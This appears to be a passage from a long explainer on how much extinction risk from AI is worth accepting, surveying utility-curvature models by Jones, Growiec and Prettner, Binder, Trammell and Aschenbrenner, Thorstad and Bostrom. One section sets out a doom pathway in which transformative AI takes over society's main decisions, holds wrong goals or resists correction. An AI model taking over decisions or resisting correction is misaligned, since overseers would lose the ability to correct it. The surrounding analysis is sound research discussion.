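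A curvature above 1 also limits how much utility wealth can add. The second term of the formula is then negative and rises toward zero as consumption grows, so utility approaches ū but never reaches it. At a curvature of 2, doubling today's consumption provides half of all the utility that more wealth could add, and doubling it again provides another quarter. At a curvature of 1 or below, there is no limit, and enough wealth can outweigh any risk short of certain death.

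### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how long people should run an AI that makes them richer but might kill them all. He supposed that it raises consumption by 10% a year, instead of the usual 2%, and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. He said he had made up the risk figure to illustrate the trade-off. For simplicity, he assumed that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that survivors keep their new level of consumption forever.

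Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

(yearly risk of extinction) × v(c) ≤ (yearly growth),

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American policymakers' figures imply about $250,000 for a year of life, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so Jones sets v at 6 today. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, people should continue until v reaches 10.

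The value of life, v, rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for another dollar. At a curvature of 1, it rises very slowly. It equals 6 + log c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level, so consumption must grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. At a curvature of 2, v is 7c − 1 and reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57%.

| Curvature | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterward (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
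|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the best choice at all three curvatures is never to start, because v is already above 10/2 = 5. So even someone with a curvature of 1, who would accept a one-in-three overall chance of extinction when the risk is 1% a year, would accept none at 2%.

Poorer people should be more willing to gamble. By the same formula, someone with a curvature of 2 and half the average American's consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 times their annual consumption. They would run the more dangerous AI for about five years, at a total risk of about 10%, while an average American with the same utility function would refuse to switch it on.

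### Why longer life counts for more

In a second model, people face a single risk of extinction when they adopt the AI. Jones calculates the break-even probability of extinction, which is in effect a Faust parameter with prosperity as the benefit instead of answers. He assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. He discounts the future by a further 1% a year, after allowing for births.

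At a curvature of 2, a year is worth 7 − 1/c. Adding up all future years, with the discount rate and the death rate together making 2%, gives these totals:

without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325

with AI and 10% growth: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7

The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. In each line, 350 is what life would be worth if everyone were at the ceiling from the start, and the number subtracted is the loss from starting below it. Faster growth can only reduce that loss, so even unlimited wealth on the first day would raise the total to no more than 350 and the acceptable risk to no more than 7.1%.

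Suppose the AI also halves the death rate, so that life expectancy rises to 200 years. The total becomes 7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10), or about 458, and the acceptable risk rises to 29%. Nearly all the increase comes from longer life, since the acceptable risk would still be about 26% with the lower death rate and no extra growth.

Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as existential risk because medicine adds years of life and extinction takes them away. Wealth only improves years that already have six-sevenths of their maximum value. His results for other cases follow the same pattern.

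| Curvature | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth, half the death rate | Unlimited wealth, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

At a curvature of 3, the risk worth taking for wealth alone is close to Aaronson's 2%. At a curvature of 1, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for unlimited wealth. Jones finds this result unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1.

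Longer life also justifies only a limited risk. With a curvature of 2, 10% growth and this discount rate, the acceptable risk would be only about 53% even if nobody ever died of anything but the catastrophe. If extra years also lose value at the rate Bostrom assumed, the 29% falls to about 22%.

When Jones discounts the future much less, the acceptable risk for unlimited wealth alone drops to about 3% at a curvature of 2, because extinction would destroy more of what people value. Adding the lower death rate raises it to 91%. That figure depends heavily on his assumption of a fixed birth rate, under which a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In another of his examples, where the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of at most 50%, which seems the safer guide.

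Jones's model, like Bostrom's simple one, treats a chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of the same share of the population, though Jones acknowledges that many people would be more cautious about extinction. The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner give a reason for this caution in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025). Unless people are purely selfish, having children partly makes up for their own deaths, but nothing makes up for extinction. A parent who feels that difference would find a 29% risk of extinction too high.

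### Growiec and Prettner's planner

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much lower figures. They consider "transformative AI", which would do every economically valuable task better than people. In their account, the chance of doom depends on whether this AI arrives, whether it then takes over the main decisions in society, whether its goals are wrong from the start, and, if they are right at first, whether it resists correction when circumstances change. If each of these four has a probability of one half, the chance of doom is 19%.

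In their model, a takeover is also necessary for very fast growth, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back, so the benefit comes with the danger. An AI could cause a disaster without being hostile. It might maximize a measure of human welfare that leaves out something vital, such as oxygen, or stop working after everyone had come to depend on it.

Their main measure is the break-even probability of immediate extinction, at which a benevolent planner is indifferent between a takeover and ordinary growth of 1.75% a year. These are their results with a discount rate of 3%.

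| Curvature | 5% growth after takeover | 10% growth | 30% growth | 40% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40% | Any risk below 100% | Any risk below 100% | Any risk below 100% |
| 1 | 9% | 20% | 45% | 53% |
| 1.5 | 0.11% | 0.18% | 0.28% | 0.30% |
| 2 | 0.0005% | 0.0009% | 0.0012% | 0.0012% |

When the curvature of the utility function is at or below 1, the planner accepts a high risk, and how high depends strongly on growth. Above 1, the planner accepts only a tiny risk, however fast the economy grows. In the preferred case, with a curvature of 1.5 and 30% growth, the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28%. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would want at least 196 years of rapid growth first, compared with 42 years at a curvature of 1. If the danger kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, a planner with a curvature of 1.5 would never choose the AI.

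Patience has opposite effects on the acceptable risk on the two sides of a curvature of 1. At a curvature of 1, cutting the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the acceptable risk from 45% to 88%, because the distant future is then extremely rich. At 1.5, the same cut lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%, because that future would be little better than the one people would have anyway.

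At a curvature of 2 and 10% growth, Jones accepts more than 5,000 times as much risk as Growiec and Prettner do. The main reason is how close people today are to the ceiling in each model. The slightly different growth and discount rates explain very little. Jones chose ū so that a year of life would be worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at subsistence, the least a person can survive on, and measure today's consumption as a multiple of it.

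Working backward from their results gives consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence. The 47,000 looks like annual consumption in dollars, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year. At a curvature of 2, people would then already have 99.998% of the utility that any amount of wealth could give them, and a year of life would be worth about 47,000 years of consumption. They would therefore accept almost no risk to get richer.

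The acceptable risk is much higher with a more realistic ratio of today's consumption to subsistence. Jones puts American living standards at about 50 times those of the least developed countries. If today's consumption is 50 times subsistence, the acceptable risk in the preferred case rises from 0.28% to about 9%. With Jones's value of life, it is about 16%. Both figures are still well below the 45% or more that the planner would accept at a curvature of 1, so acceptable risk still differs greatly between the two sides of 1, but the near-zero tolerances probably don't hold.

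### What fixes the curvature

Economists infer curvature from ordinary choices about work, saving and investment. Growiec and Prettner write that most estimates for individuals are above 1, and they treat 0.7 to 2 as the reasonable range. They cite a 2006 study by the economist Raj Chetty, who inferred curvature from how people's working hours respond to their wages. If the value of extra money fell very quickly, people would work much less whenever their pay rose. Chetty's average estimate was about 1, and he found values above 2 hard to reconcile with the data.

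That average falls right on the boundary, and ordinary choices can't easily show which side of it people are on. Curvatures of 0.9 and 1.1 give values for a doubling of income that differ by only about 7%. For a millionfold increase, the value at 0.9 is about four times the value at 1.1. At 0.9, unlimited wealth has infinite value, while at 1.1 it is worth only about 15 times as much as a single doubling. No survey of wages or savings covers increases of that size.

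Someone whose curvature is 2 at every level of wealth must also refuse a coin flip between unlimited riches and losing slightly more than half their income. Some people would, but many who turn down small gambles might well take this one. If so, their curvature is not constant, and estimates from ordinary incomes will understate how much they would risk for enormous ones.

Different choices also imply different curvatures. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell points out that people seem to have a high curvature when they choose safe bonds over better-paying stocks, but a low one when they save for a future in which they expect to be richer. Smoothing consumption over time is very different from tolerating extinction risk, but Growiec and Prettner use a single number for both, and they call this uncharted territory.

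Trammell also doubts that the ceiling on utility is fixed. He imagines economists in a medieval kingdom whose only consumer good is the horse. They would correctly find that each additional horse brings less benefit, and would conclude that utility has a ceiling. Yet a middle-class American today is arguably better off than anyone could be with unlimited horses and nothing else. In his model, utility comes from many distinct goods, and the ceiling rises in proportion to their number. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), he concludes that standard models typically understate the benefits of growth.

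If AI brought unlimited wealth and enough new goods to double the ceiling in the worked example, the highest acceptable risk would rise from 7% to about 54%. But ordinary growth produces new goods too, so the benefit of AI would be smaller, and nobody knows how many radically new goods remain to be invented. Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that technology could in principle advance many times faster with little change in real GDP growth. If so, "10% growth" and "30% growth" are poor descriptions of what people would be gambling for.

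Average growth also doesn't show who gets richer. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), an AI boom might shrink households' share of the economy, and they can't protect themselves by buying founders' stakes and other private shares. Above a certain curvature of utility, they would veto AI development even if it benefited society as a whole. They would not veto it if they could buy those shares and stopping AI cost little. A low tolerance for AI risk can therefore come from a fear of being left behind, and better access to the profits might reduce that fear.

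### Paying to reduce the risk

Someone who would accept a 29% risk if they had to may still pay a lot to reduce it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

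In Jones's main case, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. With a curvature of 2, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This calculation counts only the interests of people now alive. Jones compares this spending with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

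Nobody has measured how much such spending would reduce the risk, so he also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, usually because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. These results depend on the ranges he chose for the unknowns, but they show that large spending can make sense even without any concern for future generations.

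Growiec and Prettner calculate an even larger sacrifice. At a curvature of 1, with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Consumption would fall sharply at first, but growth would return people to today's standard of living in about seven years and take them far above it soon afterward.

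In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) avoids converting lives into money by modelling a regulator that limits both the monthly chance of losing control of AI and the number of months by which safety work may delay development. With development at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A company that put all its computing power into safety research before resuming development could reduce this to 8%, even if the research was only just productive enough to meet both limits. In one version of this plan, customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

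Gan reports the risk and the lost services separately, so a regulator would still have to decide whether an 8% risk was acceptable. If loss of control meant extinction, then by Jones's figures for a curvature of 2, that risk would be slightly too high to accept for unlimited wealth, but well within the acceptable limit for an AI that also halved the death rate.

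## Future generations and the risk of standing still

Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent anyone from being born afterward. People who count that second loss usually accept far less risk than people who don't. But humanity could also die out after refusing the gamble, in a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Anyone who cares about the distant future therefore has to compare the risk of accepting with the risk of refusing. If refusing is dangerous enough, they may accept more risk than someone who cares only about the living.

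### Everyone who might live

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of the world's population with one that kills everybody (recounted in Thorstad 2023, *High risk, low reward*). Recovery from the first war would take centuries. Parfit held that the second would be many times worse, although it kills only slightly more people, because all the lives that might have followed would also be lost. Other philosophers have added that extinction would leave humanity's projects unfinished and end its art, science and cultures.

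In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that the supercluster contains ten trillion stars and that ten billion people could live around each.

Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology as fast as possible, although the argument may seem to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades, while extinction would forfeit everything. Since 1% of a billion years is 10 million years, he calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

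At that rate, having the technology a year sooner justifies an added risk of at most one in a billion. Someone who counts only existing people could accept up to 0.8 percentage points for the same gain, about eight million times as much. In the earlier example, getting answers to the great questions 200 years early justified a risk of about 0.04% if humanity would last 10,000 years, but the limit falls to four in a billion if it would last a billion years.

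These limits depend on treating a good life as equally valuable whenever it occurs. Bostrom thought his conclusion could hold even with some discounting of the future, but the figure of 10 million years could not hold with much. If a year's delay made the future worth 1% less, a one-percentage-point cut in risk would justify waiting only about a year. Utilitarians commonly reject such discounting because happiness doesn't seem to matter less when it comes later.

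### Ten billion expected lives

Häggström works through an example with a much smaller future. He takes Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10¹⁶ people may yet live on Earth, which is what a billion people at a time, each living for a century, would add up to over a billion years. If a new AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity, the expected loss is

10¹⁶ × 0.000001 = 10 billion lives.

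That is more than the present population of the world. Counting only people alive today, the figure was 8,000.

Almost no benefit to the living could outweigh a loss on this scale. Suppose that a successful gamble would save all eight billion people now alive, and that each of them counts as much as one future person. The highest acceptable risk would still be under one in a million, compared with 97% in Bostrom's simplest model for existing people. Giving possible people less weight raises this limit substantially only if the reduction is drastic. The limit is about 0.08% if each possible person counts for a thousandth of an existing person, and 44% if each counts for a millionth.

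Häggström sympathizes with this way of thinking but no longer relies on it. Under Bostrom's larger estimates, which include space settlement, even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of catastrophe can mean the loss of trillions of expected lives, and by that reasoning it would be impractical to cross a street. Häggström now considers future generations an "impractical detour" in arguing for action on AI, because the danger to people alive today is reason enough.

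This may be good advice for a campaigner, but it gives up a strong objection. Häggström puts the present risk at a double-digit percentage, and Bostrom's calculations show that someone who counts only the interests of people alive today might accept such a risk.

### The person-affecting reply

Bostrom also considered the person-affecting view in 2003. On that view, extinction would have cost each of the six billion people then alive about 40 years of life, a loss he compared to other great tragedies such as poverty and disease. Preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else. He added that some living people might survive long enough to share in a cosmic future. They would need technology to arrive quickly, so a person-affecting utilitarian would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against that of dying in a catastrophe. His 2026 paper quantifies this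 tradeoff.

The main argument for the view is that a person who never exists is not deprived of anything, so if humanity ends, no unborn child suffers or misses the life it might have had. But any large policy changes when people meet and conceive, and therefore which sperm fertilizes which egg. Two policies would eventually lead to entirely different populations, so, as Bostrom notes in a footnote, there would typically be no future person whom either policy made better or worse off. A strict version of the view therefore has a consequence few people would accept: it gives no general reason to avoid burying waste that will poison people in the year 2500, provided their lives are still worth living.

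Counting possible people also has troubling implications. If every additional good life makes the world better, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one that flourishes, which Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion". Couples would also have some moral reason to have children they don't want. And the eight billion people now alive would make up less than a millionth of everyone who counts, so almost any sacrifice by them could be justified.

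A person can reject both views and still think extinction much worse than eight billion deaths, for example because it would destroy everything earlier generations worked for. This reason is equally strong however many stars people might settle. It supports a risk tolerance well below Bostrom's 97%, but not necessarily as low as one in a billion.

### Adding the baseline risk

Most of these limits assume that humanity keeps its whole future if it refuses the gamble. Let b be the baseline risk, and suppose that a successful gamble removes it. As before, G is the value of success and catastrophe is worth 0, but S is now the value of the present course if no catastrophe happens. Refusing is worth (1 − b) × S and gambling is worth (1 − p) × G, so the break-even probability is

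p* = 1 − (1 − b) × S / G.

The baseline must leave out the danger of the gamble itself. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, but he attributed more than half of that to AI. Without AI, his figures leave about 7%. If the present course is worth 100 and success is worth 102, then

p* = 1 − 0.93 × 100 / 102 = 8.8%.

The answers alone would justify 2%. Most of the rest comes from removing the other dangers.

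On the impersonal view, S and G both consist almost entirely of the same vast future, so S/G is very close to 1 and p* is very close to b. The rule is then to take the gamble if its risk is smaller than the risk it removes. In this example, the impersonal view permits a 5% risk and forbids an 8% one, however much living people want the answers. If success would remove only half of the baseline risk, the limit falls to 3.6%. Bostrom's 2003 maxim, "Minimize existential risk!", can therefore support building a dangerous machine when doing so would remove a larger risk.

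### Risk that builds up and risk taken once

Even with a baseline of 7% by 2100, people could wait to decide. How much waiting adds to the danger depends on the kind of risk they face. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains a distinction that apparently originated with Bostrom. A state risk, such as the one posed by nuclear arsenals, comes from being in a dangerous situation and grows with the time spent there. An asteroid, for example, is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, also called a transition risk, comes from moving to a new situation and doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. Launching a superintelligence is mostly a step risk.

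Avoiding a single 2% risk is worth about 20 years of waiting if the state risk is 0.1% a year. It is worth more than 17,000 years if the only other dangers are natural ones, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) cite an estimate that natural dangers have less than a one-in-870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. The case for hurrying therefore depends on dangers that people have created.

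State risk also shortens the delay worth accepting for greater safety. Bostrom treated a delay only as lost time, which made a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of the transition worth a delay of 10 million years. If humanity also faces a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe every year it waits, the same cut is worth a delay of only about ten years.

### When to stop waiting

Binder proposed a simple model of this choice in 2021, which Bostrom mentions among the earlier work on timing. It assumes that the only goal is to maximize the chance that humanity reaches a safe future. A superintelligence either secures that future or causes extinction. Let λ be the yearly background risk of extinction and a(t) the chance that a launch after t years would succeed. The chance that humanity survives until the launch and the launch then succeeds is

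P(t) = e^(−λt) × a(t).

Another year of waiting raises this chance as long as a(t) grows by a larger percentage than λ. The best moment comes when the two rates are equal. Suppose that safety work reduces the launch risk at a steady rate k. The risk at the best moment is then

r* = λ / (λ + k).

If the risk starts below r*, people should launch immediately. The table gives r* for several background risks and rates of safety progress.

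| Yearly background risk | Launch risk falls 1% a year | Launch risk falls 10% a year | Launch risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 (natural dangers) | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.0002% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 1.4% |
| 2.5% | 71% | 19% | 3.5% |

With a background risk of 0.1% and a launch risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 38 years. Humanity's chance of reaching the safe future is then about 95%, compared with 50% for an immediate launch. The last row uses the yearly death rate of an average person in Bostrom's 2026 model, and its 19% matches the launch risk he found for the same rate of safety progress. The two views therefore lead to nearly the same rule here. They differ in whether the danger of waiting is human extinction or the deaths of people now alive.

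In the model, launching the machine eventually becomes the better choice, however dangerous it is, because a constant background risk makes extinction certain in the long run. If a launch today has a 50% chance of success and the background risk is 0.1% a year, it is never worth waiting more than 693 years, because by then the cumulative chance of extinction from background risk alone would have reached 50%.

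The model also shows why different decision-makers might launch at different times. A government that puts its own yearly chance of destruction at 1% would launch at a risk of 9%, while humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk fell below 1%. A new safety technique that cut the launch risk from 20% to 5% could therefore do harm if it led that government to launch when it would otherwise have waited for decades.

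### Growing out of danger

Binder assumes that background risk stays the same until somebody launches a superintelligence. In a 2020 working paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a student at Columbia University, argued that economic growth could reduce it. He suggested that people may be living in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Faster growth would raise the risk at first but make the safer period arrive sooner. He summed up his position as "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety", a line quoted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*.

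He later developed the argument with the economist Philip Trammell. In their simplest model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology, so faster progress means less time exposed to the risk at each level. If the risk eventually falls quickly enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving, faster progress improves that chance. If it falls too slowly, catastrophe is certain at the current pace, but a permanent acceleration can sometimes make survival possible. If it never falls, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping progress forever also makes catastrophe certain, because the risk then never falls.

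In a fuller model, people can give up some consumption to reduce the risk. At first they give up nothing, and the risk rises with technology. As they get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety and the risk eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a theory that pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer. Humanity has a chance of lasting survival in this model only if the curvature of utility is above 1. Jones finds that wealth alone justifies little risk in that same range, as do Growiec and Prettner.

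In the paper's simulation, the curvature is 1.5 and the yearly risk is about 0.1% today. The risk starts to fall around 2049, and the chance that humanity never suffers a man-made existential catastrophe is about 65%. Skipping ahead by ten years of progress raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. Some of the inputs were chosen to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% is an illustration rather than a forecast.

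One reader of the earlier paper asked whether speeding through made sense if humanity was still low on the curve, and another thought the argument would fail if the peak was high enough. In the simple model, a high peak doesn't change the result for lasting survival, but it matters to anyone with a shorter horizon. In the simulation, the yearly risk climbs to nearly 0.18% before falling. Freezing technology at today's level, with a yearly risk of 0.1%, would therefore be safer for more than two centuries. Someone concerned only with their grandchildren's safety would have a reason to stop, even though counting every future generation would be a reason to continue.

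These results apply less well to AI. They are about speeding up all technology together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which speeding up only the dangerous part makes catastrophe certain when survival had been possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that society chooses its safety spending well, though they acknowledge an argument that actual policy is far from optimal.

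The conclusion is weaker still if the danger comes from developing a technology rather than having it. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, the pace makes no difference, and stopping is safest. If experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once, faster progress can increase the risk. The 2025 version of the paper considers both the danger of developing technologies and the danger of having them (state risk), and concludes that the growth rate that minimizes risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. That is a good argument against ending technological progress, but it doesn't show that a particular AI system is worth a 2% risk.

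### If the danger never passes

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the time of perils will end soon. He begins with a model by Ord in which every century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r.

The future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% a century, but 999 if it is 0.1%. Removing all of this century's risk, while leaving later risks unchanged, adds just one century's worth of value, whatever the risk per century. So people who think the risk is very high have less reason than they think to treat reducing it as overwhelmingly important.

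These assumptions greatly reduce the expected loss in Häggström's example. If each century contains about ten billion lives, the expected number of future lives at 20% risk per century is 40 billion, not 10¹⁶. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction then means an expected loss of about 40,000 future lives instead of ten billion. Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024) that correcting three common errors brings the value of reducing existential risk well below leading estimates.

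The future regains its great value if the danger is brief. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century afterward. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the same cut is worth 2.8 centuries, and if it lasts fifty, a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares this to the situation of a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. Someone who faces this risk for a weekend should do a great deal to survive, but someone who faces it for a year will almost certainly die and might do better to enjoy the time left.

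He considers Aschenbrenner's argument one of the best for expecting the danger to pass, but he has several objections. Aschenbrenner's first model tied risk to consumption, whereas most pessimists fear AI and engineered diseases, which depend more on technology. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* defends this choice by arguing that an idea does no direct damage until somebody uses it. The later model with Trammell ties risk directly to technology, which largely meets the objection.

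Thorstad's other objections are harder to answer. Safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them toward it. Safety also benefits the whole world, so each country has an incentive to leave the expense to others. Even perfect cooperation might not be enough. A united world would have twenty times as many people to protect as a country with 5% of the world's population, and only about six times as many as India or China. Thorstad thinks a lasting period of safety would require a far larger change.

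He leaves out the possibility that AI itself ends the danger, because he thought it raised too many questions for one paper. A reader of a summary by Harris objected that this possibility was the main reason most people believed in a time of perils. The omission matters a great deal for the Faust parameter. If humanity would otherwise face a 20% risk every century, and a successful AI would reduce it to 0.1%, refusing forever is worth four centuries and success is worth 999. The break-even probability is 1 − 4/999, or 99.6%, which is higher than Bostrom's 97% for existing people. If success lowered the risk only to 10% a century, it would be worth nine centuries and the break-even probability would be 56%. If success left the risk at 20%, it would bring no gain in safety to justify any gamble.

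These limits assume that the alternative to launching now is never launching. If another century of work could make the launch completely safe, waiting would carry only that century's 20% risk, so launching now would be justified only if its risk were below 20%.

### Which facts would decide

How long to wait depends most on the background risk without AI, which is hard to estimate from history. Humanity has survived 81 years since the Trinity test. The chance of surviving that long is 92% if the yearly risk is 0.1% and 44% if it is 1%, so the record doesn't clearly favor either figure. In Binder's model, when safety improves by a tenth each year, the acceptable launch risk is 0.9% if the yearly background risk is 0.1% and 9% if it is 1%.

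That rate of improvement is uncertain. Researchers could estimate it by checking whether safety methods developed during a delay work on more capable systems. If the methods don't work, a delay mainly prolongs the other dangers. Evidence that countries spend more on preventing catastrophes as they get richer, and that the spending works, would support Trammell and Aschenbrenner. If new dangers kept appearing faster than defenses, Thorstad's short future would be more likely.

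The 99.6% limit depends entirely on whether a successful superintelligence would keep humanity safe for thousands of years, which is the hardest fact to establish. Tests before a launch might show that a system behaves well, but they couldn't show that it would prevent wars or contain new weapons centuries later.

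## Which decision rule applies when everything is at stake

Bostrom's 97% and Jones's 4.9% are very different limits, but both come from comparing expected values. A person could accept all the assumptions behind such a limit and still refuse a gamble whose risk is well below it, because losing would end everything. Several rules from decision theory and gambling permit that refusal. They differ in how far they lower the limit, and most of them have strange implications in other cases.

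### Double or nothing

One argument for maximizing expected value is that someone who takes many small, independent gambles will probably end up with close to the average result, and so should choose the gambles with the best average. This argument fails for gambles that risk extinction, because there is only one humanity and its loss can't be offset by gains from other gambles.

A better argument starts from each person's prospects. Suppose 1,000 people are trapped. One rescue plan will certainly save a random 900 of them, and the other has a 95% chance of saving everyone and a 5% chance of saving nobody. Each person is more likely to survive under the second plan, which also has the higher expected number of survivors. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, mention formal arguments that rest on similar principles, namely that what is better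 for everyone is better overall and that it doesn't matter who gets which benefit. This reasoning extends to extinction, as long as only those people's lives are at stake.

In the 2022 *Conversations with Tyler* episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian. Cowen asked whether he would play, and keep playing, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried first wanted to assume that the two Earths could never interact, since people from one might otherwise have settled the other anyway, and then went along with the hypothetical. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would end in "nonexistence", Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an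 enormously valuable existence".

If success doubles the value of the world, the break-even risk of catastrophe is 50%, so a 49% risk is just acceptable. If the gamble is repeated, each round multiplies expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, and ten rounds raise it by about 22%. But the chance that anything survives ten rounds is 0.51¹⁰, or about 1 in 840. All the expected value comes from that outcome, in which the world is worth 1,024 Earths. After 100 rounds, the expected value is about seven Earths, and the chance of survival is about six in 10³⁰.

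The easiest way to refuse is to deny that a second Earth is worth as much as the first. If it adds less than 96% of the first one's value, even a single round is a bad bet. A high ceiling on value helps much less. Suppose each new Earth counts in full until the total reaches 100 times the present value, and further Earths add nothing. Maximizing expected value still means playing six rounds, with a 98% chance of destroying everything.

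Bankman-Fried later went to prison for fraud. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, reports that the sentencing judge described him as "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life on earth". The judge added that he had spent customers' funds that "were not his to use". Misusing customers' funds is a good reason to convict someone, but it doesn't show what is wrong with the expected value calculation.

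### Tiny chances of enormous value

Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it prefers a tiny chance of a large enough prize to any sure thing. Beckstead and Thomas call nearly the same property "recklessness". In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that is good for ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. He then offers 100 years at 99.8%, and keeps going, each time multiplying the years by ten and lowering the probability by a thousandth of its value. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

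Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory must accept one of three unattractive conclusions. A reckless theory recommends making all the trades. A "timid" theory says that at some point no prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in probability. A theory that is neither reckless nor timid must allow each ticket to be better than the one before without the last being better than the first. Francis, in *Summary*, gives everyday examples of the first two. Borrowing from a loan shark to pay for a party because you might win the lottery is reckless, and letting yourself run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shop is too timid.

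Under a reckless theory, no maximum acceptable risk applies to every benefit, because a large enough benefit can justify any chance of extinction short of certainty. Someone who would never accept a risk above 2%, whatever the benefit, has rejected recklessness. But that person might accept a 1.9% risk for the answers to the great questions and refuse a 2.1% risk for something a trillion times better.

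Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity can be even harder to defend. Suppose a device has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer changes it so that it has a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of saving 999, which is clearly an improvement. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one. After 1,000 changes, the device has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. On a theory that ranks the original device at least as high as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, at least one of these changes is not an improvement.

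If the timidity comes from a ceiling on total value, the importance of helping people today can also depend on what happened long ago in distant galaxies. If enough good lives had already existed there, ending extreme poverty here would add almost no value.

Recklessness has its own problems. Under a reckless theory, any chance of an infinite reward, however small, is better than any guaranteed finite reward. Bankman-Fried also named infinity as the point where his way of thinking got "really wacky". According to Beckstead and Thomas, someone who is unsure which moral theory is right and weighs the theories by expected utility must act recklessly if they have any confidence in a reckless one.

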